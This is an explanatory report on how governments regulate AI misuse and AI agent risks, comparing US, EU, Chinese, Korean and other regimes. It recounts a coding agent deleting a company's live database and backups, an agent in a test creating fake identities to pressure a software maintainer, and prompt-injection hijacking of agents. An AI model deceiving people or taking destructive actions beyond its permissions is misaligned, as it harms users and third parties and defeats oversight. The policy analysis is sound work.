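# Government responses to AI misuse and AI agent risks, and how experts judge them

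## What are AI misuse and agent risks, and what tools do governments have?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or a state to cause harm, for instance to defraud someone, hack a network or develop a weapon. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, using tools such as a web browser or a company's databases. Agent risk is the risk that an agent's own actions cause harm that neither the company that built it nor the person using it intended. Governments have responded to both problems with laws, tests, prosecutions and promises obtained from companies, and experts disagree about whether the response is adequate.

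The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI models that can do many kinds of task, draws a similar distinction between "malicious use" and "malfunctions" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Malfunctions are a wider class than agent risk, since a chatbot that invents a court case also malfunctions. But a person can catch the chatbot's error before acting on it. An agent's mistake may already be an action, so people have fewer chances to step in.

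### Two ordinary cases and a blurred one

A common form of misuse is the "family in distress" call, in which a swindler uses an AI clone of a child's voice to convince a parent that the child is in trouble and urgently needs money. The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its report on 2025, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). It received 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that victims lost to cyber-enabled crime. Older adults lost $352 million to AI-related scams, according to AARP, the American organisation for older people, which adds that victims often do not report fraud. Distress calls account for a small part of the AI-related losses. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* puts them at just over $5 million.

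Agent risk differs from misuse because an agent can cause harm that nobody intended. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire live database of PocketOS, a small software firm that serves car rental companies, in about nine seconds. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, relies largely on the account of the firm's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was made by Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes, when its login details did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud host, which also deleted the live data and its backups. Three months of reservations were missing until Railway recovered them from separate disaster backups.

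Suppose a criminal tells an agent to steal customer records from one company. The agent can't get into the company's systems directly, so it breaks into a supplier that the criminal never mentioned and disables a hospital's booking system in the process. The theft is plainly misuse, but the outage is harder to classify because neither the developer nor the criminal intended it, yet it would not have happened without the crime.

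Both parts of this invented case resemble real events. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Symantec found an agent that attackers had designed to run a whole cyberattack without human intervention. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes an agent in a British government test, one of several that reached real outside systems in 2026, that went further than asked. It created fake online identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code, though no one had told it to deceive people. In the invented case, a court could at least hold the criminal who set the goal responsible. If the person who set the goal was doing something lawful, it is much less clear who should answer for the hacking, a problem that ABC News discussed in *Autonomous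 AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

Agent failures can also involve misuse. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger misuses someone else's agent by hiding instructions in a website or database. An agent that reads them may start working against its own user. Users can also exploit an agent without any technical trick. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run office vending machines. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5, and across the experiments people could easily manipulate its decisions.

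### Who can prevent what

Most of these cases involve four parties. The developer builds the model, the deployer puts an AI system to use, the user gives it instructions, and the victim bears the harm, often without having dealt with any of the others. The deployer and the user may be the same person, as they usually are when a scammer clones a voice. There may also be other companies between the developer and the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues, who study the European Union's AI Act, distinguish the provider of a model from the provider of the system built on it. In the PocketOS case, Cursor provided the system.

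A developer can test a model before release, train it to refuse harmful requests, watch for abuse and close criminals' accounts, but it cannot foresee every use. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can download and run the model. The developer then loses most of its control, because it cannot recall the model or stop others from removing the safeguards. A deployer decides what an agent may access and which actions need a human's approval. Users can refrain from crime and check an agent's work, though checking everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Victims can do little in advance. A parent who gets a call that seems to be from their child in distress may stop the scam by calling the child back on a known number, but a car rental company's customer cannot supervise the coding agent used by the company's software supplier.

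Several parties had a chance to prevent the PocketOS deletion. A more cautious model might have stopped and asked. Crane pointed out that Cursor's own published advice stresses human approval for privileged operations, yet the agent did not have to get confirmation. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that the agent held an access token with full permissions and had called an old interface that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. Railway has since added the delay. A change at any one of these points would probably have been enough, so it is hard to say whose failure it was. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem and argue that agents make it worse, because a deployer often knows much less about the model than its developer does, and the developer knows little about the setting in which the agent works.

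### What governments can do, and when

Government tools are easiest to sort by the moment at which they apply.

| When | Tools | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Testing for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards; licensing, under which a developer needs official permission to release a model | Tests miss behaviour that appears only in real use |
| During use | Monitoring; duties to report incidents | Officials learn only what someone notices and passes on |
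| After harm | Prosecution of offenders; liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused | The damage is done, and its cause may be hard to trace |
| At any time | Guidance; voluntary commitments by companies; the government's own defences | No law obliges companies to follow guidance or keep a voluntary promise; defences cost public money |

Governments can keep a dangerous model from reaching the public at all only by acting before its release. For downloadable models, this is close to the only chance they get to act. But tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Safety training can fail when a user merely rephrases a harmful request in the past tense, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. Licensing has the same problem, since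 a licence is only about as reliable as the tests on which officials base it.

Government tools that apply while an AI system is in use depend on information held mostly by companies. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, now require developers to share part of it. Incident records also need to be kept up to date. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a public incident monitor. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classes the deletion as an incident because it directly harmed the company and its customers. The entry's AI-generated summary lists "significant data loss" but omits that Railway recovered the data, so an official who relied on it would be wrong about how the incident ended.

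Existing criminal law can work well after harm has occurred if there is a criminal to prosecute. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months for AI Voice Impersonation* (2026) reported the case of David Anthony Sanchez, who used an AI-generated recording of a popular streamer's voice to persuade the organisers of a cryptocurrency project that the streamer had agreed to endorse it. They sent him about $260,000. He pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, and prosecutors needed no special AI offence to send him to prison. The PocketOS case has no equivalent defendant, so the remedy would be a civil claim. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether present liability law is adequate for such claims, because claimants struggle to trace harm to a particular design choice and much of the relevant information is not public.

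The last group combines voluntary commitments with governments' own defences. Governments can obtain voluntary commitments quickly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out their plans for finding and limiting severe risks, and 12 companies published or updated such documents in 2025. There is little evidence so far on how well these promises work over time. A government's own defences include stronger protection for critical infrastructure and better tools for detecting AI-generated content. Governments can also support the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which makes it harder to turn a chatbot's advice into a pathogen. Unlike everything else in the table, these defences do not require anyone to establish who was at fault, so they can help even when the attacker is a foreign state that no domestic court can reach.

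### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a difficult choice about how early to use their stronger tools. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and put it at the centre of their report. AI systems improve fast, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early "can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", they write, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

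Some rules impose extra duties on developers based on how much computing power they used to train a model. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which a threshold based on training does not count. The rules may therefore miss some of the models that lawmakers meant them to cover.

The report itself illustrates the danger of waiting. It draws on evidence published before December 2025 and describes agents that could not yet plan and book a trip. By September 2026, PBS News was explaining how agents had come to break into computer systems unsupervised, in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026). This suggests that a legislature, which typically needs years to draft and pass a major law, will nearly always be relying on outdated information.

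Part of the delay arises because developers have commercial reasons not to disclose what data they trained on and what problems they met. The subject is also hard to study. Measuring how much AI helps people build a weapon would be expensive, and law and ethics limit what researchers may try.

One reply to the dilemma is that rules can help produce evidence, so governments need not simply wait for it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They note that calls for more evidence also helped delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s. They conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to find and study risks, and they list 15 goals to that end. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise holds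 that carefully tailored policy can speed up scientific understanding.

I think the argument is persuasive for some tools and not for others.

 

A duty to report incidents or to let outsiders test a model produces information even if the feared harm never occurs. A licensing scheme or a ban imposes most of its burden at once, whether or not anyone learns from it, so the dilemma Bengio and colleagues describe largely remains for those measures. Reporting still requires people to write the reports and people in government who can understand them.

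### Four kinds of expert judgement

People on every side of this argument appeal to expert opinion. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public comments bring to American regulators, points out that no single body is in a position to form an expert consensus on AI. Experts have instead made different types of judgements, and it is easy to quote one type as if it answered a question that another type addresses.

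An opinion survey asks people what they believe or would favour, for example whether they think outside audits would reduce risk. The result depends heavily on whom the organisers invited and who replied. A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds, where participants see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Agreement at the end can mean that good arguments persuaded people, or that those with minority views grew tired of disagreeing with the group.

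A forecast estimates how likely an event is by a given date. Forecasts are useful because people can eventually check whether the events a forecaster rated at 20% happened about a fifth of the time, but they don't determine what a government should do about those events. A scenario describes a possible future without necessarily giving its probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains both, with forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to faster progress.

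In scored country comparisons, researchers rank countries by governance readiness, meaning how far each has laws, institutions and procedures in place to deal with AI risks. These comparisons can show that one government has an incident hotline and its neighbour has none. But a country can rank first without being well prepared if the others are worse, and a law may earn points long before anyone enforces it.

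The report by Bengio and colleagues is a research synthesis that summarises what the published evidence supports and where it is lacking. More than 100 experts contributed, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so anyone who cites it for or against a particular law is adding their own inference. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a collective statement from a scientific meeting in May 2026, has a narrower purpose. It sets out which research problems scientists should tackle first, given the spread of autonomous agents and the growth of misuse, but does not establish which rules governments should pass.

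## What do governments now require of frontier AI developers?

The European Union and a few US states impose the firmest legal duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The US federal government relies mostly on developers' promises. China regulates AI services offered to the public, South Korea has a safety law with very small fines, and the United Kingdom has no general AI statute.

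Most legislators distinguish frontier developers from ordinary software companies by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's threshold is 10^26 operations and the EU's is 10^25. A developer can work out before training starts whether it will cross the threshold, but the count is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no compute threshold. That definition suits a survey of risks, but if a law used it, companies would struggle to tell whether the law covered them.

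The table compares seven regimes. An eighth, Illinois's SB 315, resembles the New York law and adds a duty to undergo audits.

| Regime | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcer and top penalty | Since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | None | Signed 29 September 2026; first deadlines 31 December 2026 |
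| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | State attorney general; $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, register with the state | State attorney general; $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
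| EU AI Act | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU; extra duties generally above 10^25 operations | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the most powerful models also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | European Commission; 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| China, generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Content rules; security assessment and algorithm filing for services that can sway public opinion | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies; penalties under existing laws, suspension of the service | 15 August 2023 |
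| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI businesses generally; extra safety duties from 10^26 operations | Find, assess and reduce risks across the system's life | Ministry of Science and ICT; 30 million won (about $20,000) | 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace on fines |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | AI businesses generally | Cooperate with government policy | Government may investigate and advise; no fines | 2025 |

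### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI of every kind. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists under its parent company, SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

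The two-page text describes four layers of control, similar to those in a bank. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well its behaviour matches its makers' intentions, both in training and in use. An internal team then checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and oversees the fixes.

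The first layer addresses both problems from the previous section. It covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, which are mainly misuse risks. It also asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, which almost exactly describes agent risk. Mascellino connects that wording to a series of disclosures by three of the signatories, whose models had reached outside systems during tests.

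The September text gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee by then.

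Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the existing deadlines is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will presumably check. Each company sets its own standards, so two companies could both pass while holding themselves to quite different levels of safety. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices, which would help if the meetings produce something specific.

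The Accord has no legal force. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Until then, the main penalty for breaking a commitment is embarrassment. A regulator could in principle treat a broken public promise as consumer deception, but it would have to show that the company had misled people, which is harder to prove than a missed deadline.

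An executive order that Trump signed the same day requires nothing of developers. It directs federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Existing legal definitions stay as they are for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), but the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). A new definition could matter more than the change of name if Congress or an agency later used it to decide whom a rule covers.

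### Voluntary testing before release

The federal government also tests models before release, again by agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs the tests, had agreements with five developers by May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) names Google, Microsoft and xAI as the new partners. Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their 2024 agreements. CAISI may also evaluate models after release.

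Companies can choose which federal promises to make, so these five testing partners are not the same group as the companies that signed the Accord. Microsoft agreed to testing but did not sign the Accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five.

In June 2026, Trump set up a broader, voluntary review of new models through Executive Order 14409. The review lasts up to 30 days, and the order states that it is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This fits the view in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. The administration went over the detailed framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but declined to publish it. Fortune (2026) questioned how officials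 would enforce a voluntary process and whether the secrecy would undermine public confidence in it.

Secrecy also causes practical problems. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models. Some feared that customers would switch to closed models that appeared to have government approval. The framework reportedly also has companies keep a submitted model in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access during the review. These restrictions would hinder a developer that uses its newest model in its own work, and would give it a reason to avoid the voluntary review.

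Officials can change a voluntary process in weeks as models change, and developers may share more with a testing body that cannot punish them for what it finds. But voluntary review is least effective with the developers that most need it. If tests reveal a dangerous ability a week before a planned launch, under the order the company still decides whether to launch.

### Congress and the state laws

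Congress could replace these promises with a statute, and in 2026 its members discussed at least two drafts. Both would also have preempted (overridden) state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the earlier draft in June. It would have suspended state AI rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a much stronger draft. It included a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). It would also have overridden state rules.

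Most of the argument about preemption is about what the federal law would contain. A supporter of strict rules might reasonably accept preemption in exchange for a federal power to stop a model's release, which would go further than anything in the California or New York laws. The same supporter would have more reason to refuse if Congress suspended the state laws and put little in their place.

The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, the day of the Accord. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections. The Democrats then won both chambers and will control them from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to remain in force, though the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher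 oversight.

Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to overcome a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes that obstacle because he thinks it will push a Congress inclined to regulate heavily towards lighter rules that the president could accept. The threat of a veto could equally result in no law. As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state AI laws, and an executive order cannot repeal them. However, Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

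### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. The law defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

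Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that it uses only internally, which matters because a company may run its most capable model for months before anyone outside sees it. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, but they too must report critical safety incidents and publish some information about their models, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

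SB 53 largely lets developers decide what their frameworks say. But it makes promises like those from the Seoul summit enforceable, since the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer ignores its own framework. This is an improvement on promises that companies can quietly drop, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague, because breaches of vague commitments are hard to prove.

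SB 53 also focuses on very large disasters. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers both misuse, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, and a model escaping its developer's control. The PocketOS deletion falls far below these thresholds, and so do the AI scams that the FBI counted, since damage from separate incidents isn't added together. Such cases fall under ordinary criminal and civil law, even when a frontier developer built the model.

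New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state has already opened registration for large frontier developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law follows California's in most respects, including the $500 million revenue threshold and the published framework, but gives developers much less time to report incidents. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, so New York will have officials who regularly review company filings as part of their job. California relies more on its attorney general and its emergency services office, which both have many other duties.

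Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The White House Accord calls for something similar a year earlier, but only from the companies that signed it.

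### The European Union

The EU's AI Act also covers smaller developers, because it applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, regardless of the company's revenue or where it has its headquarters. The Act defines these models partly as ones that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The company must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy to comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of this paperwork.

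Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute based on its capabilities, and a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the class even though it exceeds the threshold. The EU therefore relies less on a single number than the American states do. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the state's definitions, but changing the statute requires a new law.

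A developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. Of the duties in the table, only these require a developer to test the model itself for severe risks, rather than a particular service built on it.

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must find their own way to show they meet them. The safety chapter lists four risks for signatories to examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control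 over a model and harmful manipulation of people. The code is much more specific than the White House Accord.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before the duties began into compliance.

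The EU's maximum fines are much larger than the states'. The EU can fine a company with annual revenue of $10 billion up to 3% of that, or $300 million, whereas a first violation in California or New York costs at most $1 million. State fines apply to each violation, so multiple violations would narrow the gap somewhat. Even so, delaying a major product launch could easily cost such a company more than a state fine. The EU's power to keep a model off a market of about 450 million people is probably a stronger threat than either fine.

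The EU has meanwhile postponed another part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to one in May 2026. Most of those rules now apply from December 2027, and the ones for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028. The postponement leaves frontier developers' duties in place, but critics see it as a sign of weak resolve. Anton Leicht argues that repeated delays have undermined the Act and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) set out to test his argument in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

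### The United Kingdom and Asia

The United Kingdom has one of the best-known testing bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI), but very little law governing frontier AI developers. Developers give the institute access to test their models, though no statute requires them to. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but no such law has followed. A private member's bill that Lord Holmes reintroduced in the House of Lords in March 2025 would have created an AI authority, but it did not become law either. Existing regulators apply existing rules to AI in their own fields, so a British bank that uses a model has binding duties, while the developer that supplied it has few.

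China's Interim Measures for generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, this works much like a licence to launch. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Officials can order a company to suspend a service and can have foreign services blocked.

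These are strong powers, but China designed them largely to control content. Its rules cover a model's output in much more detail than its capabilities. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company that trains a very capable model only for internal use or for foreign customers does not have to meet the main filing duties.

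South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It combines rules on labelling and on "high-impact" uses, such as medical care, with extra safety duties for the largest models. A government decree sets the threshold for those duties at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. Developers of models above it must find, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The top fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That is too small to matter much to a frontier developer, so compliance will depend on reputation and on the wish to keep doing business in Korea.

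Japan went further in the same direction by leaving out fines. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks businesses to cooperate with government policy, and officials may investigate and give advice if something goes wrong. Japanese companies often follow official guidance without the threat of a penalty, but it is less certain that an American developer would follow advice that was expensive to carry out.

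### Twenty middle powers

Most countries have no frontier developer, so they have to govern models built abroad by companies they can't license or tax. Schwab and colleagues call the more influential of these "AI middle powers" and counted the individual provisions that twenty of them, including the EU, had in place by 30 July 2026. They looked at four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

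Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven have provisions in all four. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and only five jurisdictions have more than one provision in every area. Outside the EU, none legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Several have bodies that can test models, but almost none of those bodies can act on what they find.

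Existing duties mostly apply to the businesses that use AI. Four in five of the agencies involved received their mandates before general-purpose AI became a concern, and reporting rules often come from older regimes. A hospital might have to report an AI failure under a rule written for medical equipment, while the company that trained the model does not have to report it to anyone. Bans also address what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so they can help punish misuse after the fact but do much less to address agent risk.

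The study is a working draft, and its count gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as a sweeping ban, so a country with one strong statute could look worse than a country with ten weak ones. The finding on evaluation duties does not depend on this weighting and is more informative.

Experts disagree about whether middle powers should try to close this gap. Leicht argues that their attempts to constrain frontier developers were always marginal and now do harm, and that they should govern how people deploy models. Schwab and colleagues think governments can close some domestic gaps without waiting for an international agreement, and some governments are trying. Kenya and Nigeria, though not rich countries, are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample. Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

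Smaller countries might also benefit from rules they did not write. When the EU passed its data protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems to European standards and found it simplest to use those systems everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe Christoph's argument that AI will be different, because a developer can sell the same model in every country and prepare the extra documents only for Europe. They contrast this with Iradukunda's earlier argument that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so the cost of making a separate version for each market will lead signatories to follow the Code everywhere. Both could be right about different duties. A risk report filed in Brussels does nothing for a user in Kenya, but that user benefits if the developer trained the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon and sells the same model there.

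### Who falls outside

A developer that sells a frontier model in Europe and has a large American business now has binding duties in several places. For such a company, the voluntary commitments mostly add to what the law already requires, and in the short term the Accord mainly adds an outside auditor. Most of the gaps concern other companies and earlier stages of development.

A start-up with revenue below $500 million is exempt from the RAISE Act and most of SB 53, even if its model is as capable as a large rival's. Legislators accepted this to protect small companies from paperwork, on the reasonable assumption that companies able to pay for frontier training are usually rich. Developers can also be exempt if they use too little compute. Based on outside estimates, Schwab and colleagues place both Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere below California's threshold of 10^26 operations.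 EU rules still cover the two companies' general-purpose models if they are offered in the EU, though the full safety duties depend on whether a model counts as a systemic risk.

The rules are also much less effective once a developer has published a model's weights. Someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards has usually done far too little training to count as a frontier developer in California. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

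Unreleased models are a further problem, because an agent that breaks out of a test environment can harm outsiders before it is released. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although the Code of Practice asks its signatories to begin assessing risks earlier. California does require large developers to report on the risks of internal use.

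Suppose a laboratory in a country without an AI law trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and runs it as an agent on its own servers. The laboratory does no business in the United States and offers nothing to customers in Europe, China or South Korea. None of the regimes in the table would require it to test the model, publish a safety framework or tell any government that the model exists, even though the model could be as capable as those of the companies that signed the Accord.

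## Which rules and guidance apply to AI agents?

Legislators wrote most of the laws described above for AI models, or for products with a known purpose. Those laws also cover many AI agents, but they fit agents poorly. Since January 2026, governments have also published several documents specifically about agents, nearly all of which are voluntary guidance.

An agent's risk depends heavily on its tools and permissions. A model that can only read one person's calendar poses little danger, but the same model poses much more if it can pay a company's invoices. The company can grant that access in an afternoon without changing the model the developer tested. Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look harmless. For example, an office agent might open a customer list, compress the file and upload it to a file-sharing site. A filter that checks each request separately is unlikely to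 block any of these steps.

The "many hands" problem makes this worse because the law doesn't cover some of the companies involved. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that companies that supply an agent's tools often count as neither model providers nor system providers under the EU's AI Act. Railway, whose interface carried out the PocketOS deletion, would probably count as neither. Under the Act, makers of high-risk systems have to rely mainly on contracts to get what they need from such suppliers.

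### How the EU AI Act reaches an agent

The Act can apply both to the model an agent runs on and to the agent as a whole. If the model is one with systemic risk, its developer has the testing and security duties set out in the previous section. The agent as a whole is usually also an "AI system", and its provider has demanding duties if the system is "high-risk".

Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its intended use. It must be part of certain regulated products, or its provider must intend it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. This test works reasonably well for software that marks exams, but many agents have no single intended use, and their providers have an incentive to describe them vaguely to avoid being classified as high-risk. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission proposed to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk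 unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

Some agents are still hard to classify as high-risk or not. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a legal agent that analyses leases, which might become high-risk once someone uses it to assess evidence in a lawsuit. They also cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The PocketOS agent would probably not be high-risk, because writing software for a car rental business is not one of the listed areas.

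The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, so for now the Act's main safeguards for agents are the duties it places on developers of the underlying models.

### Misuse

Criminals can run their own agents or hijack somebody else's. The Act addresses both mainly by placing duties on the model's developer. Signatories of the Code of Practice must test a model with tools attached, as it would work inside an agent, and must allow a safety margin for unlikely but severe harms. Their security measures must also guard against a model copying itself out of the developer's systems.

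The usual safeguards, such as a model refusing to explain how to build a weapon, are less effective for AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues consider what could happen if someone hijacked an agent that gives financial or health advice. The agent could slowly steer a user by choosing what to emphasise and when, while each exchange still looked sensible.

Outside evaluations at set intervals can miss this kind of harm. Suppose evaluators test a model in March and find it acceptable. A company then builds an agent on it and connects the agent to customers' bank accounts, and an attacker hides instructions in the invoices the agent reads. A second evaluation of the model in September might again find nothing wrong, because the danger comes from combining the model, the accounts and the invoices. The Code requires developers to keep monitoring their models after release, which should catch some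 of these cases, but not those visible only to the company that built the agent.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use or performance. That wording is broad enough to include hijacked agents. But the attacks the article lists, such as poisoned training data, mostly involve tampering at one point in a system's development or use, so it gives providers little guidance on an attack that unfolds over weeks.

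### Poor performance and weak oversight

Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent. Accuracy is easy to measure when a system sorts photographs that have already been labelled. It is much harder to define for an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy, because reasonable officials would disagree about the right answer.

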